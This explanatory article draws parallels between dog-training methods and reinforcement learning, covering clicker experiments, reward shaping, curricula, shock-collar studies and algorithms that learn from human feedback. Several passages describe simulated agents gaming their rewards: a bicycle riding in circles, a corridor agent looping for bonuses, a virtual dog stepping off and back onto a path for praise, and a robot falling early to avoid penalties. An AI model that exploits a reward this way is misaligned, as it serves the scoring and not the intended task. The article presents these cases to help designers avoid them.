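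Next, the dog had to learn to connect the odour with the reward. Many trainers teach this by hiding a toy with the target or soaking a towel in its scent, but then the dog may learn the smell of the toy, especially if the target is faint. At Auburn, the trainer stood behind a tall box that contained the odour and pushed a ball out through a hole at the height of the dog's nose, so the dog took the ball while its nose was in the odour. This stage had no pass mark. Over ten trials, the trainer lured the dog less and less, until it went to the hole by itself.

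The dog then searched three of these boxes, only one of which held the odour. It earned the ball for a visible reaction to the smell, such as a sudden turn of the head, and for keeping its nose at the hole for two seconds. If it had fewer than eight successes in a session of no more than ten trials, it had another session. The odour moved between boxes in a nearly random order. If the next box in that order was one where the dog had just given a false alert, the trainer could choose another box to avoid rewarding the mistake, but the trial then counted as a failure.

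Next, the dog learned to sit in response to the odour, with five boxes to search. It had to sit facing the right box within ten seconds of sniffing it, with its front paws no more than 60 cm away. If a dog smelled the odour but stayed standing, the trainer could prompt it or lure it into a sit, but trials with help did not count. A dog advanced after at least six trials if the last three were correct and unaided.

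For the distractor stage, the team switched to low boxes and put other smells in some of them. One held mineral oil, which they used to dilute the target, and another held a glove like those they wore to handle it. The glove would expose any dog that had learned the smell of the gloves instead of the target. The dogs also had to sit sooner, within three seconds. Because the boxes were new to the dogs, the team put the target in easy positions near the start of the row for the first few trials. Good trainers often relax one demand while they raise another. Dogs now needed four correct trials in a row.

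In the last stage the dog worked off the lead. The handler stayed behind the start of the row and the trainer stood about 2.5 metres to the side. The dog had to sit and face the box within three seconds and hold the position for two more, again four times in a row. At each of the last two stages, the researchers moved a dog on after ten sessions even if it had not passed. This kept the experiment on schedule, but a working school would do better to keep practising or go back a stage.

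Gilchrist and colleagues had an explicit rule for when to make a task easier. In another of their experiments, puppies learned to stay sitting, starting with one second. After three successes in a row, the required time rose by three seconds. After two failures in a row, it fell by three seconds. If a puppy alternated between success and failure, the time stayed the same. Many trainers do the same by feel, but a written rule stops an impatient trainer from raising the requirement too soon and a cautious one from staying at an easy level for weeks.

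### Does a click help?

When a trainer throws a ball to reward a dog for sitting correctly, the dog may have looked round for the ball by the time it lands. A marker, such as a click, is supposed to fill the gap between the behaviour and the reward. According to *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020), Skinner advised the public in 1951 to use a toy cricket as a marker, sounding it as soon as the dog made the right movement and then giving the dog food.

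Lazarowski and colleagues tested this on 28 Labradors, about ten months old, that had never done formal scent work. They split the dogs into two groups of 14, matched for sex and keenness on the ball. For one group, the trainer clicked at each correct response and then threw the ball. For the other, the trainer just threw the ball. Before training, the click group heard 20 clicks, each followed by the ball. The other group also got the ball 20 times, while the trainer pressed a silent dummy clicker.

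The average number of trials at each stage was as follows:

| Stage | Click, then ball | Ball only |
|---|---|---|
| Sit on command | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| React to the odour, three boxes | 39.2 | 34.7 |
| Sit at the odour, five boxes | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| Add distractors | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| Off the lead, trainer at a distance | 36.0 | 68.2 |

Only the last difference, 36 trials against 68, was statistically significant. The averages add up to about 212 trials for the click group and 257 for the ball-only group, so the click saved less than a fifth of the training overall. The saving in the last stage may be an underestimate, because five ball-only dogs and no click dogs reached the ten-session limit without passing.

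The researchers then gave every dog a ten-trial test with new distractors, including paprika and fish oil, and a handler who did not know where the target was. The click did not improve detection. The click group found 94% of the targets and the ball-only group 98%, a difference that could easily be chance, and both groups had a false-alert rate of 7%. But the click group's alerts were more precise. Its dogs faced the right box in 92% of trials, compared with 69% for the ball-only group, and sat about 9 cm closer to it. When the dogs searched a sports complex for six hidden targets, both groups alerted unaided to about four. The click group pointed at the source in 59% of those alerts and the ball-only group in 38%. Five dogs took the tests without having met the training standard, which may explain some of this gap in precision.

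Finally, the researchers ran a session of ten trials in which no dog got the ball. The click group still alerted to 98% of the targets, while the ball-only group managed 85% and got worse as the session went on. The comparison was lopsided, because the click group went on hearing the click. It suggests that a click can stand in for the ball for a short time, but says nothing about how those dogs would have behaved in silence. (*Keeping performance up when targets and rewards are rare* deals with longer periods without reward.)

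Videos of a sample of sessions suggest that the click helped because it came sooner than the ball. The click came about one second after the correct response, while the ball took more than three seconds to arrive, with little difference between the groups. In that time, ball-only dogs looked up, looked back at the trainer, or stepped backwards to catch the ball, and the throw then rewarded whatever they were doing. One dog got into the habit of lifting a paw. The trainer could reduce this problem by standing close and throwing quickly, but the rules of the last stage did not allow that, which fits with the two groups' results diverging at that stage.

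Most earlier studies had found no benefit from the click. Gilchrist and colleagues compared food alone, food after a click, and food after the spoken sound "chee" in three experiments with a total of 254 puppies. The click group did not do significantly better in any of them. In the sitting experiment, the puppies that got food alone sat for significantly longer than those that heard "chee", with the click group in between. *Function matters*, a review of clicker research, covers five comparisons, four of which found no advantage for the click. In the fifth, the animals also heard a tone after wrong responses, so the click may not have caused the advantage.

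Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues pooled six studies and reported a medium-sized effect. However, those studies compared animals' behaviour during clicker training with their behaviour before any training. They are good evidence that training with clicks and food works, but they don't show whether the click adds anything to the effect of the food.

The results most likely differ because the dogs had to learn different kinds of behaviour. In most of the earlier studies the behaviour was simple and the food came promptly, close to the dog. A dog that has touched a cone has finished the task, whatever it does in the next two seconds, but one that has to sit close to a box and stare at it can spoil its position before the ball lands. Distance alone does not seem to be enough to produce a difference. Gilchrist and colleagues tested it directly with the cone and found no significant difference, although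 the click group got furthest on average, and with 25 puppies per group the experiment could have missed a small effect.

The trainer's skill probably matters too. *Training pet dogs for eye-tracking and awake fMRI* suggests that a click adds little if the trainer's timing is poor or if a professional can time other signals equally well. One trainer, experienced with both methods, trained all the Auburn dogs and necessarily knew which group each dog was in. Repeating the study with several trainers would show how much of the benefit depended on that person. For now, a click looks worth using when the dog has to hold an exact position and the reward is slow to reach it. It also helps with sensitive explosives, because the trainer can mark the alert at the source and give the ball somewhere safer.

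### Rewards that almost never come

The designer of a policy faces the same shortage of early successes. A reward is sparse if the policy rarely earns it, for instance because it is given only for completing a whole task. Suppose a task needs ten correct actions in a row, and an untrained policy has a 20% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the task about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). Until its first success, every return is zero, so the update rule described earlier leaves the policy unchanged.

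When a reward does arrive, the algorithm has to work out which of the preceding actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A simulator records each reward at the step where the policy earned it, which avoids delays like the three seconds a thrown ball spends in the air. But the action responsible may still be many steps back. For example, a stride may cause a fall a second later.

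The estimates of expected return mentioned earlier ease the problem. If the estimate jumps when the robot gets its foot onto a step, the algorithm can strengthen the action that put it there without waiting for the end of the course. This is the closest thing in reinforcement learning to a click, since both give feedback as soon as things start to go well. However, the algorithm can only learn these estimates from rewards the policy has received, so they don't help before the first success, whereas a dog trainer can click at anything that looks promising.

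To get a policy to its first success, designers commonly either add rewards for partial progress, which engineers call reward shaping, or make the task easier at first, which they call a curriculum. The names are confusing because what dog trainers call shaping is more like a curriculum.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. It had to learn to balance and to steer to a distant goal at the same time. An untrained rider would almost never reach the goal, so they rewarded the program for driving towards it but did not penalise it for driving away.

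The bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function was encouraging this. It rewarded the bicycle for heading towards the goal on one half of each circle and did not penalise it for heading away on the other. The bicycle could keep collecting rewards for as long as it stayed upright, while a bicycle that reached the goal would have no further to go.

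Dog trainers seldom run into this particular problem because they usually end the trial when they give the reward. After a puppy had earned its food, Gilchrist and colleagues threw a second treat to the other end of the pen to bring it away from the spot, and the next trial began from there. The bicycle's reward function paid out continuously with nobody to call a halt. (*Rewards earned without doing the job* covers the many other ways in which a reward can go wrong.)

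Randløv and Alstrøm eventually trained a program that reached the goal. Cook reports in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that this took 1,700 practice rides and that the bicycle still could not travel in a straight line.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. The designer gives every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ called its potential. The potential might reflect how close the state is to the goal, for example. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

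F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount as in the return. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. They also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this second result, showing that it still holds when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how actions change the state.

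A corridor of five cells shows the difference. The agent starts in cell 1 and can step left or right. Reaching cell 5 earns 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The designer then adds a bonus of 1 for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. Walking straight to the goal earns 4 in bonuses plus 10 for arriving, a total of 14. Going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for 100 steps earns 50, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal, much as in the bicycle example.

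To use a potential-based bonus instead, the designer could give cells 1 to 5 the potentials −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. A step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns −2 − (−3) = 1, and the step back costs the same amount:

- From cell 2 to cell 3 and back, with the forward bonus: 1 + 0 = 1
- From cell 2 to cell 3 and back, with the potential-based bonus: 1 − 1 = 0

Going back and forth now gains nothing, however long it goes on. Walking straight to the goal still earns a total of 14.

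The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three steps with γ = 1, the bonuses are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

and everything in the middle disappears. For any γ and any number of steps N, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result:

return with bonuses = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. But it may be able to choose where the episode ends, so Φ(s_N) can still distort its behaviour. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, the worthless ending brings in 1,000 and the good one only 110. The remedy is to count the potential as zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out. In the corridor, each episode's bonuses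 then add up to 4 whatever the agent does.

A bonus whose total never varies can still help because it arrives early. The agent gets a hint at its first step to the right, when the reward for reaching the goal may still be thousands of attempts away. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed how this works for algorithms that keep a running estimate of how good each action is. An agent that receives the bonuses learns exactly as it would if it received none but started with the potentials already added to its estimates. This kind of shaping therefore acts as a head start, and in that respect it is more like a collie's inborn tendencies than anything a trainer does during a lesson. A badly chosen head start can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, the agent may take extremely long to find the goal for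 the first time.

Robot designers rarely use bonuses of this kind. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robot controllers have relied on simpler bonuses with no such guarantee. In its tests on a simulated humanoid, potential-based bonuses made learning only slightly faster, though they were easier to tune because their exact size mattered less. Designers also have good reason to want some rewards that change the best policy. For example, they often want the finished robot to move smoothly, and a penalty for jerky movement would be pointless if it cancelled out.

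Dog trainers could hardly use the method. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Murthy and Reddy, 2025) points out that an animal has to interrupt what it is doing to collect each reward. The cancellation also depends on taking reward away from the learner for every step back, and a trainer can't take back food the dog has eaten, so trainers have to change the task to help the dog progress.

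### Raising and lowering the difficulty

Curricula carry over between dogs and policies much more easily. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikita Rudin and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated robots on terrain of graded difficulty. Robots that crossed their patch moved to a harder one, and those that covered less than half the distance their commanded speed called for moved to an easier one. Apart from the numbers, Gilchrist and colleagues used the same rule for sitting puppies.

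Tong and colleagues asked what the best rule would be. They simulated a learner that had to perform a sequence of actions and a teacher that decided how many actions the learner had to get right for a reward. The teacher saw only successes and failures, as an animal trainer does. The obvious strategy, adding one action whenever the learner was doing well, worked when the learner had a reasonable chance of getting the new action right by luck, but failed abruptly when that chance was below about 15%.

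The reason was extinction. Suppose the learner can reliably perform five actions and the teacher starts asking for six. The learner performs the five, gets the sixth wrong, and gets no reward. Repeated failures weaken the fifth action, then the fourth, and so on back to the first. If the learner finds the sixth action soon enough, the reward restores the others. Otherwise, it loses the whole sequence and has to start again. Tong and colleagues compare this to an animal losing motivation when a task suddenly becomes too hard.

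To find a better strategy, they used a planning program that estimated the learner's hidden state and looked ahead. It kept returning to easier tasks before moving up again. From this they derived a simple rule that worked about as well in the cases where they could compare the two:

- If the success rate is high, make the task harder.
- If it is lower but still improving, leave the task alone.
- If it is falling, make the task easier.

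Gilchrist and colleagues made the task easier after a fixed number of failures, whereas this rule uses the trend in the learner's success rate. A learner that succeeds only 30% of the time can stay at its current level if its success rate was 20% a little earlier. A dog trainer could try this with only a notebook.

Tong and colleagues also tried the rule on neural-network policies in two simulated tasks inspired by animal behaviour. In one, the policy had to follow a broken, winding scent trail and got its only reward at the far end. It never earned that reward when trained without a curriculum, but it learned the task when given six levels of trail, from easy to hard. The adaptive rule worked better than choosing levels at random or only ever moving up, and the policy forgot less during training. In the other task, the policy had to find the source of faint, scattered cues, and the adaptive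 rule again worked better.

All of these learners were simulated. The paper proposes trying the rule on laboratory animals, and the methods to do so already exist. *The impact of learning on perceptual decisions* describes using algorithms to adjust the difficulty of odour problems while rats were learning them, and to counteract any preference for one side. *High-Throughput Automatic Training System for Odor-Based Learned Behaviors in Head-Fixed Mice* describes training without a human trainer. At first a machine releases a drop of water and moves the spout forward until it touches the mouse's mouth, which is a motorised form of luring. Neither study was designed to compare an adaptive schedule with a fixed one. A direct comparison in dogs would be more useful to trainers than another simulation, because real dogs also get tired, bored and full.

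Designers can also change the bonuses, rather than the task, during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys such methods. Some base the bonuses on demonstrations or advice, some reward exploration, and some use a large pretrained model to help. Using a model may save designers a good deal of work, but a bonus written by a model can reward riding in circles just as easily as one written by a person.

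A simulator makes possible a kind of backward chaining that few animal trainers could match. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained an agent on an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. They started the agent near the end of a recorded successful game, where a reward was only a few moves away. Once the agent at least sometimes did about as well as the recording from that point, they moved its start earlier. A dog trainer can start a dog beside the last box in a row, but can't return it to the middle of an earlier search with everything exactly as it was. An engineer can also save a copy of an agent before making the task harder and go back to that copy if the agent loses earlier skills, whereas a dog that loses skills has to learn them again.

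## Giving praise and correction by hand

In most dog training, a person decides within a second or two how to respond to the dog's latest action. The trainer can give the dog something it wants, withhold it, or do something the dog dislikes. Engineers have trained robots in much the same way, using a person's button presses instead of a reward function.

### What to give and what to hold back

Psychologists sort a trainer's options by whether the trainer adds something ("positive") or removes something ("negative"), and whether the behaviour becomes more or less likely. The examples below follow those in *Improving dog training methods* (Vieira de Castro, Araújo and colleagues, 2021).

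| | Behaviour becomes more likely | Behaviour becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Trainer adds something** | Positive reinforcement: a treat for sitting | Positive punishment: a jerk on the lead for pulling |
| **Trainer removes something** | Negative reinforcement: pressure on the lead stops when the dog sits | Negative punishment: play stops when the dog jumps up |

Reward-based trainers use treats and may briefly withhold play or attention, but they avoid jerks and pressure. Trainers who use all four methods often call their approach "balanced".

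Food is a popular reward because a trainer can give it quickly and many times in a row. Praise by itself is a much weaker reward. In *Shut up and pet me!* (2015), Erica Feuerbacher and Clive Wynne let dogs choose between a person who petted them and a person who praised them. The dogs preferred petting, and they stayed hardly any longer with a person who praised them than with one who ignored them.

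Withholding a reward also affects the dog. A 2026 review, *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, describes a randomised trial of clicker training in which some dogs got a reward for every correct response and others for only 60% of them. Both groups learned equally fast, but the dogs with fewer rewards did worse on a test of "pessimism". In this kind of test, a dog learns that a bowl in one place holds food and a bowl in another place is empty. The experimenter then puts the bowl somewhere in between, and researchers treat a slow approach as a sign that the dog expects nothing. It's a fairly indirect measure of mood, but it suggests that trainers shouldn't skip rewards without a reason. (*Keeping performance up when targets and rewards are rare* covers one good reason.)

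### Electronic collars and recall

An electronic collar shocks the dog when the trainer presses a button on a remote control. Supporters value it because it works at a distance and may stop a dog from chasing sheep or cars. *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) analysed videos of 63 pet dogs, 51 of which had come for training because they chased things.

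The dogs were in three groups of 21. Trainers nominated by the collar manufacturers' association used shocks with one group and trained another group without them. Trainers from an association that opposes the collars worked with the third group and gave food about five times as often. Training lasted up to 150 minutes over five days. Every dog wore a collar, live or dummy, so that the person scoring the videos wouldn't know its group.

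| | Shock collar | Same trainers, no shocks | Reward-based trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came at the first command | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Sat at the first command | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Did not come at all | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Average delay before coming | 1.35 s | 1.24 s | 1.13 s |

The first two columns make the fairest comparison, because the same people trained both groups. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the shocks did not measurably improve obedience. The reward-based trainers got better results, but that may be because they were better trainers. They also worked in spring, while the other groups trained in a snowy winter.

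In a commentary with the same main title as the study, *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, Sargisson and McLean (2021) objected that the study didn't test chasing. The dogs spent about 70% of the time within a metre of the trainer, mostly on a lead, and obeyed well from the first day. Sargisson and McLean also pointed out that the owners took over the training on the last day. They argued that the shocks were too mild, and that one or two strong shocks at the moment of attack would work better. In their reply, *Response*, Cooper, Mills and China (2021) said that the trainers had followed the manufacturers' advice, and that strong shocks are risky because owners often get the timing wrong.

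The two sides also disagreed about the statistics, and both overstated their case. Sargisson and McLean argued that the difference in how quickly the dogs came would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. The original paper gives a P value of 0.04 for this difference, but its test statistic implies about 0.004, so 0.04 is probably a misprint. The reply claims that the key findings would all remain significant after such a correction. However, the P value for coming at the first command was 0.015, and the standard correction for even four tests would require a value of 0.0125 or less.

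The welfare results were mixed. *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs* (Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues, 2014) had already examined stress in the same 63 dogs. The dogs trained with shock collars yawned and yelped more, although yelps were rare. But the dogs with reward-based trainers had the most cortisol in their saliva. Cortisol also rises with exercise and excitement, so the dogs' behaviour is probably the better guide to stress.

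### Stopping a chase

Johnson and Wynne (2024) tested chasing directly in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*. They recruited 30 dogs, kept the 19 that reliably chased a fast-moving lure, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The same two trainers worked with all three groups.

In the shock group, the trainer said "banana" and gave a shock when the dog reached the lure. Later, the trainer said the word when the dog crossed a line 23 metres from the start, and gave a shock only if it kept going. The other two groups first heard "banana" about 120 times in one session, each time followed by a treat. The trainer then ran the lure, said "banana" as the dog crossed the line, and dropped a treat in a bowl back at the start. One of these groups started with the lure moving at full speed, and the other with it stationary.

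All six dogs that completed the shock training stopped chasing within two sessions. They also passed three tests in the training arena, including one in which they were alone. Four of the six passed a final test in a new arena with a new lure. (According to the paper's abstract, 67% chased the lure in this test, but the results show that 67% held back.) None of the 11 dogs trained with food passed any test.

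The dogs yelped when they got shocks. The researchers found no other clear signs of distress, but they had limited ways to detect them. They could not code ear position or posture in running dogs, and only 9 of the 19 dogs provided a dropping for cortisol analysis every day. They also left two dogs out of the results for needing more than the 20 shocks the ethics committee allowed, and these may well have been the dogs whose welfare suffered most.

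Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024), in *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, question both the training protocols and the claim that shocks did little harm. A blog post by an advocate of reward-based training, *A critique of the “banana” shock collar study*, goes into more detail. The dogs that met the lure at full speed never practised coming back from a distance without the lure. The treat landed in the bowl before the dog had turned round, so it served more to entice the dog than to reward it. Meanwhile, the dog could keep chasing, as it wanted to. Both trainers also used shock collars in their own work.

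These objections seem right to me about the full-speed group and partly right about the other group. Three of the six dogs that started with a stationary lure learned to come back, but then ignored the word once the lure moved. A trainer following the adaptive rule in the previous section would have slowed down at that point.

The experiment shows that shocks can stop a chase quickly, but it provides little evidence about what a skilled trainer could do with food, toys and more time.

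Other studies suggest that shocks can work fast. Johnson and Wynne describe a New Zealand programme that teaches hunting dogs to avoid kiwi by shocking them when they touch a stuffed or frozen bird. In records of nearly 1,200 dogs, 89% needed only one shock in the first session. In a separate group tested a year after training, only 12.7% showed any interest in the birds. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, nobody tested the dogs with live kiwi. The dogs may have learned to avoid something peculiar to the models rather than kiwi themselves.

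Timing affects welfare as well as learning. In an experiment with beagles, also described by Johnson and Wynne, cortisol rose least in dogs that got a shock whenever they went for a toy prey animal, and most in dogs that got shocks at random and so couldn't avoid them.

Surveys of ordinary training link aversive methods to stress. In one comparison of 92 dogs, covered by the 2026 review, the 28 from aversive classes showed more stress behaviour, more cortisol after training and more "pessimism" than the 42 from reward-based classes. But the owners had chosen the classes, so the dogs may have differed from the start.

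There is less evidence about working dogs. Hall and colleagues note that working-dog trainers have largely passed their methods down to one another. *PTSD assistance dogs* (2025) describes aversive methods as relatively widespread among schools that train dogs for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. A 2021 paper by Vieira de Castro and colleagues sets out only the protocol for a trial that would have been more informative than most. The plan was to assign 30 police and military dogs to reward-based or mixed training and test them again after six months.

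DeLeeuw and Williams (2026), in *Professional dog trainers’ perspectives on training methods*, call Johnson and Wynne's experiment the only published randomised trial comparing the two approaches. They conclude that the rest of the research consistently favours rewards, though much of it is correlational. So there is little reason to use shocks to teach a dog a job. The case for them is strongest when a dog has to stop doing something deadly, but nobody has compared them with good reward-based training for that purpose.

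### Punishment without pain

Reward and punishment can have the same effect on a policy. The robot from the first section lifts its foot high 20% of the time. If getting across scores 1 and tripping scores 0, its expected return is 0.2, so getting across is 0.8 better than expected and tripping is 0.2 worse. If the designer instead scores getting across as 0 and tripping as −1, the expected return is −0.8, and the differences are still 0.8 and −0.2. An algorithm that learns from those differences makes the same changes to the policy either way.

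This holds when every attempt lasts equally long. If the robot loses a point at every step, it may learn to fall over early to end the attempt. But the robot has no equivalent of the difference between withholding a sausage from a dog and giving it an electric shock. A designer can choose penalties for convenience, whereas a dog trainer has to consider pain, fear and what the dog will come to associate with the trainer.

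### Praise as a message

When a person says "good dog", the praise could be a reward or a message that the dog is doing the right thing. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Mark Ho and colleagues (2015) tested which one people intend. Participants taught a virtual dog to follow a path to a house without walking through a garden. In one experiment they judged isolated steps, and in another they trained the dog over time. The participants' feedback was more consistent with sending a message than with giving a reward.

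This causes trouble for a learner that tries to maximise its total reward. Suppose a trainer gives 2 points for every step in the right direction, including a step back onto the path, and takes away 1 point for a step into the flowers. Stepping off the path and back on earns −1 + 2 = 1 point. The virtual dog can repeat this forever and earn more than it would by going home, like the bicycle that rode in circles.

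The trainer only meant "yes, get back on the path", and most people would understand that. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) reports three further sets of experiments, in which people again showed a strong bias towards using feedback as a message. So asking people to choose their points more carefully may not solve the problem. Engineers have instead changed how the learner interprets the points.

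### Predicting the trainer's judgement

In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's feedback. Each time the trainer responds, TAMER updates its estimate of how that person would score the action in that situation. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted score.

TAMER avoids the loop in the garden because it doesn't add up the praise it might get later. On the path, it predicts 2 points for a step forward and −1 for a step into the flowers. It ignores the 2 points it would get for coming back, so it goes forward.

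People typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and a robot may have made dozens of decisions by then. TAMER therefore shares each piece of feedback among the recent actions. A single piece of feedback doesn't show which action the trainer meant, but over many repetitions the right one should get the most credit.

TAMER assumes that a given action always deserves the same score. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. The researchers told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them how such a dog behaved. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a long way round, and a good dog took the best route.

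Participants judged every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from treats to a mild electric shock. For two rounds, the dog behaved as they had been told to expect. In the third round, every dog took the long way round. The researchers compared the scores for its first step:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Median score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +24 |
| Alright | −23.5 |
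| Good | −18 |

People who had seen a dog behave badly praised the same step that everyone else criticised. People were judging the step against the dog's usual behaviour.

### Praise that fades

MacGlashan and colleagues based a new algorithm on this finding and called it COACH, for "convergent actor-critic by humans". It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action, meaning how much better or worse it is than the learner's current behaviour:

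A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it simply acts as usual. The COACH update is the policy-gradient update from the first section with the trainer's feedback in place of the return:

change in parameters = learning rate × feedback × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

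For example, a robot comes to a low block. It can walk into the block and trip, which is worth 0, go round it, which is worth 0.5, or step over it, which is worth 1. Suppose it does its usual action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If it usually trips, its expected return is 0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.075. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would then give 1 − 0.075 = 0.925 for stepping over the block. The feedback changes as the robot improves:

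| What the robot usually does | Feedback for tripping | Feedback for going round | Feedback for stepping over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | −0.075 | +0.425 | +0.925 |
| Goes round | −0.500 | 0 | +0.500 |
| Steps over | −0.925 | −0.425 | +0.075 |

Praise for stepping over an obstacle fades from 0.925 to 0.075. The robot gets praise for going round the obstacle while it is still tripping, no feedback once going round is routine, and criticism for going round once it can do better. A dog trainer does something very similar when raising the standard during shaping.

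With a learning rate of 0.5 and a separate parameter for each action, the first praise for stepping over raises that action's parameter by 0.5 × 0.925 × 0.95 = 0.44. By the end, praise raises it by only 0.5 × 0.075 × 0.10 = 0.004. The robot's policy still shifts in the right direction, and it stays as it is if the trainer stops giving feedback.

Now suppose the robot treats the same numbers as plain rewards and remembers the latest one for each action. The reward for stepping over the block has dropped to 0.075, but the robot remembers 0.425 for going round it, from early in training. So it goes back to going round, and the trainer has to correct it again. If the trainer stops praising it for stepping over, a robot that expects reward treats the missing praise as extinction.

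If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. Real trainers' feedback only approximates the advantage. In the virtual-dog experiment, the advantage of an alright dog's usual step was zero, but people gave it −23.5. They may have been annoyed that two rounds of feedback had made no difference.

### Training a robot with a game controller

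MacGlashan and colleagues then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to go forward, go back, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give it feedback of +1, +4 or −1.

COACH matched each button press to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also gave some credit to the actions before that. For +1 and −1, this credit halved with about every half second further back. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could strengthen a whole sequence, including any mistakes. The trainer therefore needed to save +4 for a sequence without mistakes.

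The robot learned five behaviours, including following a pink ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes to teach and check. The trainer taught the robot to go to the cylinder by luring, a technique from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and rewarded the whole trip with a single +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

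TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several parts, partly because it kept forgetting what it had learned earlier. In one demonstration, the trainer used a burst of praise to teach it to stay still near the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. But when the trainer praised it once, it drove forward, because that single, smaller reward had lowered its estimate of the value of staying still.

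These results are encouraging but limited. One of the researchers did all the training and knew how COACH worked, and the team had designed the camera processing around the colours of the two objects. A test with ordinary dog trainers would show whether their timing and instincts carry over to a robot.

### Comparisons and takeovers

Later methods often avoid asking trainers for a score. One alternative is to show the trainer two short clips of the robot and ask which is better. A program then learns a reward function that agrees with those choices. Comparisons are easier to make consistently than scores, because the trainer doesn't have to remember what deserved a 4 an hour ago.

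*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) combines the two approaches. People score an agent as it acts, and the program turns scores given close together into comparisons, ignoring pairs that are nearly equal. This avoids much of the drift that MacGlashan and colleagues found, since the agent's habits change little within a few seconds. In three simulated tasks, it worked better than using the raw scores. When it pooled many people's judgements, it also outperformed reward functions written by experts.

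The person can also take over. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) calls this corrective feedback, because it shows the learner what it should have done, whereas evaluative feedback only rates what it did. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jianlan Luo and colleagues trained robot arms that worked from camera images and joint readings, with no text. A person watched and steered the arm with a hand controller whenever it was going wrong. A separate program, trained on examples of success and failure, supplied the reward. Within one to two and a half hours, the robots were almost perfectly reliable at tasks such as fitting parts to a computer motherboard. As the robot improved, the person's help faded, much as praise does.

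*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a way for a robot to learn more from each human takeover. The method treats the person's action as better than the robot's, both at that moment and in the situations the robot was about to reach. This reduced the human help needed in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. The method depends on the same correction still being right a few moments later, so applying it too far ahead could teach the robot the wrong action.

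### Strategies that need a dog

Much of a dog trainer's technique also works on a robot's policy. A person can lure the robot, praise a rough first attempt, save a big reward for a breakthrough, and stop praising what has become routine. The person can also take the controls and give the robot an exact example of the right movement, which is more precise than anything a trainer can do with a lead.

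Other techniques depend on a dog's interest in people. A trainer can get a dog's attention by saying its name, show it where to look by pointing, or calm it by standing still. The trainer also watches the dog's ears and posture for signs of confusion or fear and changes the lesson before it fails, whereas a robot arm gives no such signs unless an engineer builds them in.

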